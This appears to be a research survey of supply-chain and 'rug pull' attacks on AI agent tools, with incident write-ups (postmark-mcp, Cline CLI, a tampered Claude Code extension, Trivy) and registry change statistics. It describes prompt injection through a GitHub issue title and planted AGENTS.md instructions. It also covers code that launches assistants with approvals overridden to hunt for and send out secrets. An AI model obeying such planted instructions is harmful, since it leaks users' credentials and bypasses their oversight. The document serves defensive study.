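Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, while Shaikh and Montaruli attribute all the deliberate resistance they saw to the models. The two studies varied different things. Huang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in six of their seven clients, so they could hardly detect differences between models. Shaikh and Montaruli compared frameworks, which mostly lack the approval windows and other checks of a finished application. Nine of their twelve setups had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, but Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine. It seems safest to conclude that both choices matter, and that a framework alone offers little protection.

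The lowest rates are not a guarantee, for two reasons. First, the 45 scenarios derive from published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, and attackers can invent new ones. Second, the scenarios include rug pulls, but the breakdown by attack type doesn't list them separately. This probably matters little when a tool changes between sessions, because the model reads the definition afresh each time. A tool that turns hostile mid-session, after many useful calls, could be more persuasive, but these results don't show whether it is.

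### Changes that a model has no way to see

A model usually can't detect that a tool's definition has changed unless the client supplies the old one. If it rejects a poisoned definition, that rejection is based on the wording and doesn't show that anything changed. A careful model might flag the sentence about the "audit" address in send_invoice as suspicious, or might treat it as a normal feature that the firm had requested.

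When only a tool's code changes, as with the invoice mailer's blind copies, the model receives no information that would reveal the change. Claude Fable 5 would therefore have no more reason to refuse the call than Nova Pro, despite the gap between them in the tests, and better training against prompt injection can't fix this.

A coding agent with access to the user's files could open the package and review its code if someone told it to, but it would have to do so before the server next started. It could not do this with a remote server.

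## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Since September 2025, attackers have slipped harmful or unwanted code into new versions of published agent software packages at least four times. Only one of the packages, an email server called postmark-mcp, was a tool in the narrow sense. The others were two coding agents and an editor extension, which people install and update in much the same way, so the attacks reached users by the same route.

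### postmark-mcp

Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, offers an MCP server on GitHub that lets agents send email. A developer with no connection to the company copied this server and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16 of the copy added one line that blind-copied every email to an outside address, at a domain that seemed to be another of the developer's projects. Koi, a security company, found the line after its scanner flagged a change in the package's behaviour, and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

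According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on September 15, 2025, and released version 1.0.16 on September 17. Those dates don't fit Koi's account, in which the tool earned trust over fifteen clean versions and became part of its users' daily work. The developer could have released fifteen clean versions in two days, but users would have had only about that long to come to rely on the package. Its credibility probably came from Postmark's name, and perhaps from the developer, who maintained 31 other packages and, according to Koi, used his real name.

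The download figures also seem to conflict, since Koi reports 1,500 a week and The Hacker News 1,643 in total. Both can be right if the package was online for little more than a week, in which case Koi treated one week's count as a steady rate.

Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied each day, but acknowledges that its figures are guesses. It assumes that 20% of the weekly downloads represent active use, which gives about 300 organisations, and that each sends 10 to 50 emails a day. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, and neither Koi nor The Hacker News identifies a victim.

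The short history also affects who counts as a rug-pull victim. A user who installed the package on September 16, with a client that fetched the newest release at every launch, would have moved from a clean version to the malicious one without making a new decision. Anyone who first installed it after September 17 approved a package that was already copying email. The published counts don't separate the two groups, so the number of rug-pull victims could be far below 1,643.

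The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but existing ones would keep sending blind copies until somebody removed them.

### Cline CLI 2.3.0

Cline's command-line program is a coding agent that users install from npm. On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token, a credential for releasing new versions, to publish version 2.3.0. According to Cline's advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News, the release differed from the real program only in an added installation script. The script installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers.

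Version 2.3.0 was the current release from 3:26 a.m. to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time. The security company StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads in that period. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations the same day. This is independent evidence that the release reached real machines, but it doesn't show how many. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

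The harm was small. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, pointed out that OpenClaw isn't malicious and that the script didn't start OpenClaw's background service. The attacker's aim is still unclear. Whoever held the token could have released far worse code to the same users.

The Hacker News concludes that the attacker stole the token through a prompt injection weakness discovered by the researcher Adnan Khan. Cline had set up Claude to sort incoming problem reports on GitHub and had given it enough access to run code. Khan found that anyone with a GitHub account could put instructions in the title of a report and, through a few further steps, obtain the tokens for Cline's nightly test releases, which had the same access as the tokens for ordinary releases. Cline had introduced the weakness on December 21, about eight weeks before the attack.

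Cline's maintainers revoked the token, released version 2.4.0 and changed their publishing process so that it no longer depends on a long-lived token. Plate also advised users to watch for packages that suddenly lack their usual provenance attestations, which are signed statements of how a package was built.

### The Claude Code extension

Anthropic's Claude Code extension brings its coding agent into VS Code and related editors. On October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace distributed tampered versions of the extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice* says this affected at most 5,000 users. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so people who already had the extension could receive the malicious code without doing anything.

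The security company Phorion detected the attack. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, by Phorion's chief executive (Hall, 2026), describes a block of code in front of what otherwise looked like the normal extension. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the computer over SSH, a protocol for remote access. It then tried to turn on SSH and open a lasting connection to the attacker's server.

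The code also sent the attacker details of the machine and its user. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, these included the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or access keys. The code did not send their values, but an attacker could use the names to choose which computers to target again.

Mistakes in the code limited the damage. On a Mac, the code checked whether remote login was off, got an error because it lacked administrator rights, and skipped the step that would have turned remote login on. Cursor concluded that the attacker couldn't have logged in to most machines. Hall adds that the backdoor would still work on any Mac whose owner had already enabled remote login or did so later. Removing the extension doesn't close the backdoor, because the key and the background scripts are stored elsewhere.

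The tampered extension was on Cursor's own marketplace. Early reports wrongly placed it on Open VSX, a marketplace that the Eclipse Foundation runs for editors derived from VS Code. Phorion corrected its account on October 30, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a roundup by the news site anoni.net. Microsoft also analysed the code and found no malicious copy on its own marketplace or on npm, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

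How the attacker got the files into Cursor's marketplace is less clear. Phorion's chief technology officer said they appeared there under Anthropic's official account. A member of Anthropic's technical staff wrote that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload a copy that Anthropic hadn't built or published. The staff member also wrote that nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems or its employees' laptops. Microsoft repeated that Anthropic's systems were intact, but its source was Anthropic, so this isn't independent confirmation.

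Cursor did not give a cause in its notice, but said it had audited access, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace. Those steps fit an intrusion into the marketplace itself, though a careful company might also take them after the theft of a single publisher's password. By November 2, neither company had explained how the attacker published under Anthropic's name. An intrusion at Cursor is the more likely explanation on this evidence, but it isn't established.

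Cursor's corrections also show that a digest identifies only one exact file. The first notice named only version 2.1.313 and listed two digests, one for the Mac package and one for Windows. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese text of the notice as updated on October 30, adds version 2.1.312 and lists four digests. It keeps only one of the original two, which it now assigns to the Windows package of 2.1.312. A company that had searched its computers for the digests in the first notice would have missed three of the four packages on the corrected list.

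### The Trivy extension

Trivy is a security scanner from the company Aqua. In early 2026, attackers published tampered versions of its editor extension on Open VSX. HEAL Security traces the attack to an AI-powered bot that targeted automated build jobs at several large open-source projects. The campaign led to the theft of an access token and the takeover of Trivy's code repository, which let the attackers publish the tampered versions.

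The added code started whichever AI assistants it found on the developer's machine, such as Claude, Codex or Gemini, and instructed them in ordinary language to search for sensitive information. It contained no conventional spyware. It launched each assistant with its most permissive option, which overrode the developer's normal approval rules and let the assistant act without asking for confirmation. The extension otherwise kept working as usual.

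According to VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack*, of the two tampered versions, 1.8.12 contained instructions for the assistants to send what they found by email or messaging, while 1.8.13 contained instructions to save it in a report and upload that to GitHub. Scanners that look for known malicious code can miss such an attack because the harmful part is a paragraph of English. Open VSX deleted both versions after researchers disclosed them.

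### Tools that were malicious from the start

Many reports of malicious agent tools involve no change after approval. In January 2026, for example, someone published a VS Code extension that posed as a coding assistant from Moltbot, the open-source agent now called OpenClaw. Moltbot had no VS Code extension of its own, so this was not an altered version of a legitimate one. The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026) reports that the fake extension installed a remote-access program that gave the attacker control of the computer, and that Microsoft removed the extension.

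Two other well-known cases from early 2026 are of the same type. Attackers circulated a malicious clone of an MCP server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker, and uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, a public catalogue for OpenClaw. A user who pinned any of these tools at approval would have kept the malicious version. The remedy for impostors is better checks before approval. Counting impostors as rug pulls makes changes after approval look more common than the evidence supports.

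In the postmark-mcp case, the developer borrowed a company's name from the start, but the code became harmful only in a later version.

### What would have stopped these attacks

The table applies to a user who had approved a clean version of each package before the attack. It leaves out Trivy because fewer details about that case are public.

| Precaution | postmark-mcp | Cline CLI | Claude Code extension |
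|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the exact version approved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wait 24 hours before installing any update | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Check that the update comes from the usual account | No | No | No |
| Compare tool definitions with the approved ones | No | No | No |
| Confirm every tool call | No | No | No |
| Block installation scripts | No | Yes | No |
| Block unfamiliar network addresses | No | Probably not | In part |

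Waiting a day before installing new versions would have protected users of Cline and the Claude Code extension, because the maintainers or marketplace withdrew the bad versions within about eight and eleven hours, respectively. The weekly download count for postmark-mcp suggests that its bad version stayed up for several days. A delay also helps only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime.

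Checking the publisher fails in all the cases in the table. The developer of postmark-mcp released the malicious version from the same account as the clean ones. Cline's attacker had a valid token, and the tampered Claude Code extension appeared under Anthropic's own account. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security said of the Claude Code case that checking a publisher's name "doesn't help when the publisher is real". He recommended watching what an extension does, since a coding assistant has no obvious reason to install SSH keys. Comparing postmark-mcp with Postmark's official server would have shown that it was a copy, but users needed to do that before they first approved it.

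Asking the user to confirm each tool call would not have stopped these attacks, because the harmful step was never a separate call. Cline's script ran at installation, and the Claude Code backdoor ran when the editor loaded it. With postmark-mcp, the user would have confirmed an email to the intended recipient, and the package would have added the blind copy afterwards.

Network limits would have protected against some of these attacks better than others. The blind copies left through Postmark's own service, which the tool had to reach to work. OpenClaw came from npm, which also had to be reachable to install Cline. The Claude Code backdoor needed to contact an unfamiliar server, so a block would have stopped the tunnel and the report about the machine, but the attacker's key would still have been on the computer.

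### Has anyone attacked by changing only a tool definition?

No publicly confirmed attack appears to have worked by changing a tool definition alone. Invariant Labs and others have shown that such an attack is possible, but with servers they built for the purpose. In the Trivy case, the attackers wrote instructions for language models, but delivered them through new package code that started the assistants itself.

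In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported an attempted attack through a client's configuration. It had found a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Developers use that name for standing instructions to coding agents, and the file looked like a set of engineering guidelines. It contained instructions for Codex to change its machine-wide settings, add an MCP server of the attacker's choosing and install a malicious npm package. Forever Security's own product blocked the package. The researchers didn't know how the file had got there, but a website can place a file in that folder without the user's permission.

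When the researchers recreated the attack in isolation, usually with a harmless program in place of the real one, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. The incident itself, however, was an attempt to add a new server, not to change one the user had approved. The attack also required that the user had previously worked with Codex in the Downloads folder, because Codex follows such files only in trusted folders.

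Definition-only attacks may be missing from the public cases because attackers prefer code, which is more reliable. The extra line in postmark-mcp copied every email regardless of which model was in use. A poisoned definition works only if the model follows it, and the best recent models resisted nearly all the published attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

The other possibility is that such attacks happen undetected. Koi found postmark-mcp by scanning a package that anyone could download from npm, but a remote server can send an altered definition to a few users for an hour and then restore the old one. Investigators might have no copy to examine, since the official MCP registry stores no definitions. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that attackers aren't doing this.

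### How common are these attacks?

Case reports can't be used to estimate how often these attacks happen, because they include only attacks that somebody found and chose to publish. No one knows how many approved tools were in use or how many changed for the worse. The four cases reported in fourteen months could be nearly all of the attacks or a small fraction of them.

The figures for individual cases don't measure the number of victims either. Cursor's 5,000 is an upper limit on affected users, StepSecurity's 4,000 is a number of downloads, and Koi's figure of 300 organisations is based on an assumed percentage. These are different kinds of figures, so adding them wouldn't give a meaningful total.

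The companies that find these attacks also tend to sell protection against them. Koi ends its report on postmark-mcp by recommending its own product, and Phorion sells software that detects attacks on Macs. This is a reason for caution about their broader claims, such as Koi's claim that users had trusted the tool for months, but it doesn't cast doubt on the code they published, which others could examine.

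Known cases are probably easier to detect than unknown ones, because they involved packages in public registries, where scanners can compare one version with the next. Cline's attacker also installed a second agent, which users could notice on their machines. A provider that altered the code behind a remote service would leave no new package to scan. The exposure times of eight and eleven hours have a similar bias, because they come from attacks that defenders stopped, and an attack that nobody has noticed could still be running.

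## How often do tools change for ordinary reasons?

Published tools change often, and most of the changes look routine. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, counted about 39 rewritten server descriptions a day in the official MCP registry during the month to July 28. Anyone looking for a harmful change has to find it among many harmless ones.

This is hard even with an accurate detector. Suppose one change in 10,000 is harmful, and a scanner flags every harmful change but also 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms for each harmful change it caught. Nobody knows the true share of harmful changes. A user who gets a prompt at every change has a similar problem, the approval fatigue that OpenAI's reviewer worried about.

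### Half of the servers with several versions changed their entry

The Model Context Protocol registry is a convenient place to measure change because publishers can't edit a published entry. Any correction requires a new version, so the registry has a record of each version of a server.

Kraishan collected these records for all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. The oldest records date from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, Kraishan compared the server description, packages and remote addresses in each version with those in the next. Of these servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of the three.

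The census also reports that 40.6% of the 8,900 changed "silently", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or the destination changed. This includes harmless changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a description. About nine in ten of the servers in this group had at least one change to their description.

A more worrying group is the 370 servers that kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry checks that a publisher controls the server's name, but not the remote address. Someone who stole the right publishing credentials could therefore point a trusted name at a new machine. Kraishan writes that when the address changes, traffic from clients that already have the server goes to the new host. This should be true only of clients that look up the address again. A client that saved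 the old address in its settings would keep using it.

Servers that changed also tended to do so early, with a median of zero days to the first change. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. But users rarely approve a server on its first day, and someone who installs it in its third month does so after the early corrections have been made.

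### Do servers that change have more weaknesses?

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers, using text patterns for eight classes of weakness. Kraishan then checked 294 of the findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes, and judged 165 correct, a precision of 0.56. Precision by class ranged from 0.93 for dependencies without a fixed version to 0.17 for command injection, in which an attacker gets a server to run commands of their choosing.

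Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding compared with servers without them. This isn't the same as 2.96 times the probability. For example, if 10% of servers without silent changes had such a finding, their odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2.96 gives odds of almost 3 to 9, which is a probability of about 25%, or 2.5 times as high.

The ratio doesn't show that changing an entry makes a server less safe, or that weak servers change because somebody is attacking them. The scan captured the code at one moment, so it can't show whether the changes or the weaknesses came first. Kraishan suspects that loosely run projects both rewrite their entries often and leave weaknesses in their code. Project size could also explain the link, because servers with more code files had higher odds of a finding and larger projects may publish more updates. The 2.96 figure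 isn't adjusted for size.

Most of the weaknesses are careless settings, such as a server that accepts connections from any machine without a password. A high-severity finding is therefore poor evidence of malice, and many findings are false alarms.

### No overt poisoning, but few definitions to read

The scanner found no tool poisoning, the eighth class, in the 14,353 servers. Kraishan calculates from this sample that the true share of affected servers is unlikely to exceed 0.027%.

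That limit is too low, because the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories behind those servers. The same formula applied to 4,238 repositories gives a limit of about 0.09%. Both limits cover only overt poisoning like that in the published demonstrations, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or to read a credentials file first. The scanner's patterns would miss disguised wording. The precision of 0.56 doesn't apply to this class, since there were no findings to check.

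Still, the result is consistent with the lack of confirmed attacks that used tool definitions alone. If crude poisoning were common among public servers, a scan of this size would probably have found some.

### Why the registry has no history of tool definitions

Kraishan had to extract tool definitions from source code because the registry deliberately records none. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)* proposes a standard file that describes a remote server to clients before they connect. These files "intentionally omit" the list of tools, which clients are supposed to request from the running server. The registry's format is an extended version of this file.

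A fixed list of a server's tools would be hard to keep accurate, because servers may show different tools to callers with different permissions. The registry also couldn't easily check the list, because its working group's charter, published by Model Context Protocol, rules out hosting or running server code. The registry would have to rely on what the server's publisher says the tools are.

Kraishan nevertheless recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and publish the differences between them in a form that clients can read.

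### How much changes in a month

Bharti measured change over fixed periods, using 120 copies of the registry saved between April 30 and July 28, 2026. The copies cover 19,099 servers. For each server, Bharti compared digests of the whole entry across copies, and separately compared digests of the description, which is at most 100 characters long.

Of the servers present at the start of a 30-day period, 11.9% had changed in some recorded field by the end, and 3.3% had changed their description. The first figure was fairly stable, ranging from 11.4% to 12.3% across three non-overlapping periods.

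Compounding the daily rate of change gives a monthly figure three times the measured share. On a median day, about 1.47% of entries changed and 98.53% stayed the same. Raising 0.9853 to the 30th power implies that 64.2% would stay the same for a month and 35.8% would change.

The calculation is wrong because it assumes that each day's changes fall on a new random set of servers. Imagine a registry of 100 servers in which the same server changes every day and the others never do. The daily rate is 1%, and compounding it predicts that 26% of the servers will change within a month, but only one does. Changes in the real registry are also concentrated, though less so. Three quarters of the servers that Bharti could follow for long enough never changed, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

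New servers change more often than old ones. Bharti followed 5,594 servers from their arrival and found that the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

Bharti also looked at names that vanish from the registry and come back, since a returning name could belong to somebody else. Of 778 returns, only 43 had any difference in the entry, and 12 had a different description. Most of the disappearances were probably brief outages. The data don't include ownership, so they can't show whether any name changed owners.

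Bharti runs a commercial scanner of MCP servers and so has a financial interest in the subject, but has released the data and code behind nearly all of these figures.

### Why watching the busiest servers misses most changes

Even if a few servers cause most of the changes, re-auditing only those servers can miss most of the servers that change later. Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and then checked which ones changed later. Re-auditing the top 5% caught only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions later changed.

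Servers that have rewritten their description before are more likely to do so again. In one comparison, 13.8% of servers that had rewritten their description in the first half of the period did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But few servers have rewritten theirs before. If 50 of 1,000 servers had done so, these rates would predict changes at about 7 of the 50 and about 27 of the other 950. An auditor who checked only those 50 would find 7 of the 34 changes, or about a fifth.

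Checking more servers doesn't help much, because once the auditor has checked every server with a history of changes, the ranking has no basis for ordering the rest. The ranking also omits servers that arrive after it is drawn up, which make up about half of the servers whose descriptions change. When these are counted, checking the top 5% catches only about 10% of the servers that change. This limits what re-review can catch if it is scheduled according to past changes.

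Bharti uses "description" to mean the registry's blurb about the whole server, not the descriptions of individual tools that the model reads.

### Changes to tool definitions

To see how tool definitions change, researchers have to run old versions of a server and request the tool list from each. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCPEvol-Bench* for servers published on npm. They gathered server names from GitHub lists and two marketplaces, found 1,461 matching packages, and kept the 515 they could run, which had 9,273 versions in total. Developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the servers' first versions and removed another 22.1% by the latest versions, for a total of 54.6%.

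Rewritten tool descriptions and added tools were the most common kinds of change. Neither is suspicious in itself, but a poisoned definition would also appear as a rewritten description or an added tool.

An update made without malicious intent can also cause an agent to make mistakes. Liu and colleagues had a language model imitate developers' updates and then tested agents on the results. In one test, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original tool accepted city names and returned every train. After the update, the description of an input referred the agent to a second tool that looks up station codes. The agent used that tool, searched only one pair of stations, and missed the trains between the others.

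Many remote servers also stopped working. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 of them every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, looked more closely at a smaller set of 604 releases of 39 packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They installed each release, requested its tool list and compared it with the next release's list. The definitions of existing tools changed 2,004 times. Of these changes, 807 affected only the description or title, and 1,197 altered the input format. The releases also added 907 new tools. A client that asked the user about every changed definition would have asked 2,004 times, not counting the new tools.

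Some of these routine updates gave a tool more power. Desktop Commander is a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.35, its tool for running commands gained an input that selects the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a developer would call the update compatible. But a user who had allowed certain commands assuming one shell could no longer be sure what they would do in another. Ameur and colleagues found at least 76 compatible tool updates that added or loosened an input affecting what a tool acts on, where data goes or how something runs.

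From one sampled release to the next, popular third-party servers changed about eight tool definitions on average, while the official reference servers averaged one change for every three such steps. One third-party server, which automates mobile phones, added the same two inputs to 37 tools. The sample consists of official servers and the most downloaded third-party ones, and Ameur and colleagues say it can't give a rate for servers in general.

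### How the figures fit together

Shares of 3.3%, 11.9%, 51.1% and 54.6% look contradictory, but they are shares of different things over different periods.

| Study | What counts as a change | Share of what | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | Registry description | Servers present at the start | 30 days | 3.3% |
| Bharti | Any field of the registry entry | Servers present at the start | 30 days | 11.9% |
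| Kraishan | Registry description, packages or remote addresses | Servers with more than one version | Up to 11 months | 51.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tool modified or removed | Tools in the first version of 515 npm servers | First version to latest, different for each server | 54.6% |

The two registry studies agree more closely when Kraishan's count is taken as a share of all servers. Kraishan left out servers with only one version, which can't have changed their entries. The 4,547 servers that changed are 21% of all 21,643, close to the 19.1% that Bharti found had changed within 89 days, though the studies cover different periods and fields. The 370 servers that moved to another host are 4.2% of those with several versions, but 1.7% of the registry.

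The packages behind Liu and colleagues' 54.6% figure had 18 versions each on average, compared with about three for a server in the registry, so their tools had more chances to change. The figure also counts tools rather than servers.

If a user's ten servers changed at the registry's average rate, about one entry would change each month and one blurb every three months. But people tend to install popular servers, and the 45 packages that Ameur and colleagues considered averaged about two releases a month each. Users of such servers could face many more changes than the registry figures suggest, and most would be in tool definitions, which the registry doesn't show.

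### Changes in what a tool does

None of these four studies observed how running tools behave. Kraishan read registry records and source code, and Bharti read only registry records. Liu et al. and Ameur et al. measured change by comparing the definitions that servers returned, which can stay the same when the code changes.

Ordinary releases do change behaviour. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares the effect of the same call on neighbouring versions of well-known servers. When a request to create a code repository gives only a name, version 1.3.0 of GitHub's server creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. A similar update to Microsoft's Azure server turned off public network access by default.

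Both updates made the tool safer, and both changed its definition, so comparing definitions would have revealed them. The danger comes if the call later reaches the older version, for example after an administrator undoes an update. An agent that expected a private repository would then make the code public. The same call also had different effects in two late-2025 releases of the reference server for Git, a tool that tracks versions of source code, even though the relevant definition was identical in both.

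No census has measured how often tools change for ordinary reasons. The closest evidence is a small test by Chen and colleagues, in which 7 of 59 tools gave different answers over eleven weeks even though their servers' versions were pinned. There was no evidence of malice.

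## How far does the comparison with software supply-chain attacks hold?

In a software supply-chain attack, someone puts malicious code into a program or component that people install because they trust its source. All four attacks on agent software since September 2025 took this form. The comparison holds well for a tool's package code and dependencies, but less well for tool definitions, which are text, and for remote services, where the user has no file to check.

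### Five older attacks

In 2018, event-stream's original author handed over the npm package to right9ctrl, a contributor who had won the author's trust with a series of useful changes, according to *The event-stream vulnerability*, a case study by CNCF TAG Security, an open-source foundation's security group. On September 9 the new maintainer released a version with an extra dependency, flatmap-stream, which contained encrypted malicious code.

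npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* explains that the code tried to decrypt itself using the description of whichever program had loaded it. Only the description of Copay, a bitcoin wallet, could decrypt it, so the code did nothing on most developers' machines. When Copay's developers built a release, the code added a routine that stole the keys to accounts holding more than 100 bitcoins. Copay at first said that no affected build had reached the public, then confirmed that several versions had. Snyk's *malicious code found in npm package event stream* reports that the dependency went undetected for two and a half months, until a user thought it looked strange.

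Attackers can also compromise software without a change of maintainer, as they did at SolarWinds in 2020. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies use to monitor their networks. The attackers placed a tool on the server that turned Orion's source code into the finished product. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the tool checked every second whether a build was running and swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor. Before the swap, it checked the original file's digest, because a mismatch could have broken the build and alerted the developers. It restored the original when the build ended, so anyone who read the source code afterward would have found nothing wrong.

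SolarWinds then signed the backdoored updates and offered them on its own website. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) recounts that an Orion update from October 2019 already contained the attackers' test code, so they had apparently rehearsed. The backdoor waited about two weeks after installation before it contacted the attackers, and it disguised its traffic as Orion's own. The security company FireEye made the attack public on December 13, 2020, in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). Almost nine months earlier, SolarWinds had signed the file that FireEye analysed.

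The Great Suspender was a Chrome extension with about 2 million downloads that saved memory by suspending idle tabs. Its developer sold it to an unidentified buyer in June 2020. The buyer did nothing until October, then released an update that loaded a tracking script. CNCF TAG Security's *The Great Suspender* describes the script as a trojan posing as a legitimate analytics tool. Chrome updates extensions automatically by default, so most active users received the new version without choosing to.

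That version didn't match the extension's public source code. The script was on a separate website, where the buyer could have changed it again without releasing another update. After users exposed the script in November, the buyer released a version without it but kept the extension's permissions, so a later update could have restored the script. Google had removed the extension from its store by early February 2021.

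The attacker behind the backdoor in xz, a compression library that many Linux systems include, spent more than two years earning trust. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins with a harmless patch that someone using the name Jia Tan sent in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fakes, then pressed the maintainer to share control of what he called "an unpaid hobby project". Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023.

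In February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 of xz with a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers without logging in. Most of the backdoor was in files that looked like test data. The release archive contained a script needed to activate it, but the public source code did not. Andres Freund, a developer who isn't a security researcher, noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processing power. In one test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He warned the public about five weeks after the release, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). At that point, most of the Linux distributions that had adopted the release had done so only in pre-release versions.

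Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), hit npm in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm ran and searched the machine for passwords and access keys. It then logged in to npm as that developer, added itself to other packages and published them as new versions. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported more than 500 compromised packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), published the same day, gave a figure of over 180, probably from an earlier count. CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) names CrowdStrike, which had analysed the SolarWinds tool, among the victims.

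### How attackers get in, and how long they go unnoticed

Attackers more often imitate a trusted package than alter one. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages published on npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry between 2015 and 2019. In 61% of cases, the attacker had imitated the name of an existing package, hoping that developers would mistype the name or confuse the two packages. Infecting an existing package was the second most common method, but it can reach far more people because they already use the package. One infected package, event-stream, averaged 1.5 million downloads a week, and about 1,600 other packages used it.

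The 174 malicious packages that Ohm and colleagues studied were available for 209 days on average before anyone publicly reported them. The median was 67 days, so a few very long cases pull up the average. The longest, at 1,216 days, was an abandoned package that someone had taken over. The average is probably too high for malicious packages in general. Ohm and colleagues identified 469 but could find the code of only these 174, often in old mirrors and archives. Packages that a registry deleted within hours are less likely to survive there.

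Newer figures on how quickly malicious packages are caught also vary widely. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. But *IntelliRadar* (2024), which gathers public reports of malicious packages, picked up about 4,500 on npm and 549 on PyPI on the day they were released. The tampered Cline release was available for eight hours and the tampered Claude Code release for eleven, both at the fast end of this range.

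Of the more than 30,000 packages published on npm each day, hundreds contain malicious code, according to GitHub, which runs npm. That is on the order of one in a hundred. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found a lower rate on PyPI, about one in a thousand. Its scanner detected an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day over 37 days, or about 92 of the 91,949 packages it analysed. Both figures combine new impostors with updates to trusted packages, so neither gives a rate for rug pulls.

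*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed catalogue of attack methods. It expands an earlier list of ways to insert malicious code from 19 to 107 and links them to 94 real incidents. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) adds an online tool for browsing and extending the catalogue.

The catalogue assumes an attacker who starts with only public information and no special access. This covers right9ctrl and Jia Tan, who began as strangers and persuaded maintainers to give them access. It leaves out a publisher who plans a rug pull from the first release, because Ladisa and colleagues exclude attacks by a project's own maintainers. Anyone using the catalogue as a checklist for agent tools would have to add that case.

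### What carries over to agent tools

Four features of older software supply-chain attacks apply to agent tools with little change, and three have already appeared in attacks on agent software.

| Feature | Older example | Example in agent software |
|---|---|---|
| The code changes but the trusted name stays the same | All five attacks | postmark-mcp |
| Updates arrive without a new decision by the user | The Great Suspender | Claude Code extension |
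| A stolen credential lets an attacker publish | Shai-Hulud | Cline CLI |
| Harmful code arrives through a dependency | event-stream, xz | None of the four known attacks |

The gap in the last row will probably close. Local MCP servers are mostly npm and PyPI packages with ordinary dependencies, so a worm like Shai-Hulud can reach them even if its author knows nothing about MCP.

Reading a project's public source code isn't enough to rule out harmful code, in agent tools or in other software. With SolarWinds, The Great Suspender and xz, at least part of the harmful code was missing from the source that a reviewer would normally read. Kraishan's scan of MCP servers could miss such code too, because it covered source code repositories and not the packages that users run.

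Delayed or selective attacks are also old. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, 41% of the packages checked for some condition before doing anything harmful. Agent tools with dormant triggers are a variation on this.

Attackers don't always need to build trust slowly, as Jia Tan did. The developer of postmark-mcp simply borrowed another company's name.

### What is different about agents

A new description of an MCP tool can change what an agent does, even if no code changes. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that many clients don't show these descriptions to the user by default. By contrast, if the buyer of The Great Suspender had changed only the extension's description in the Chrome store, nothing would have happened on anyone's computer.

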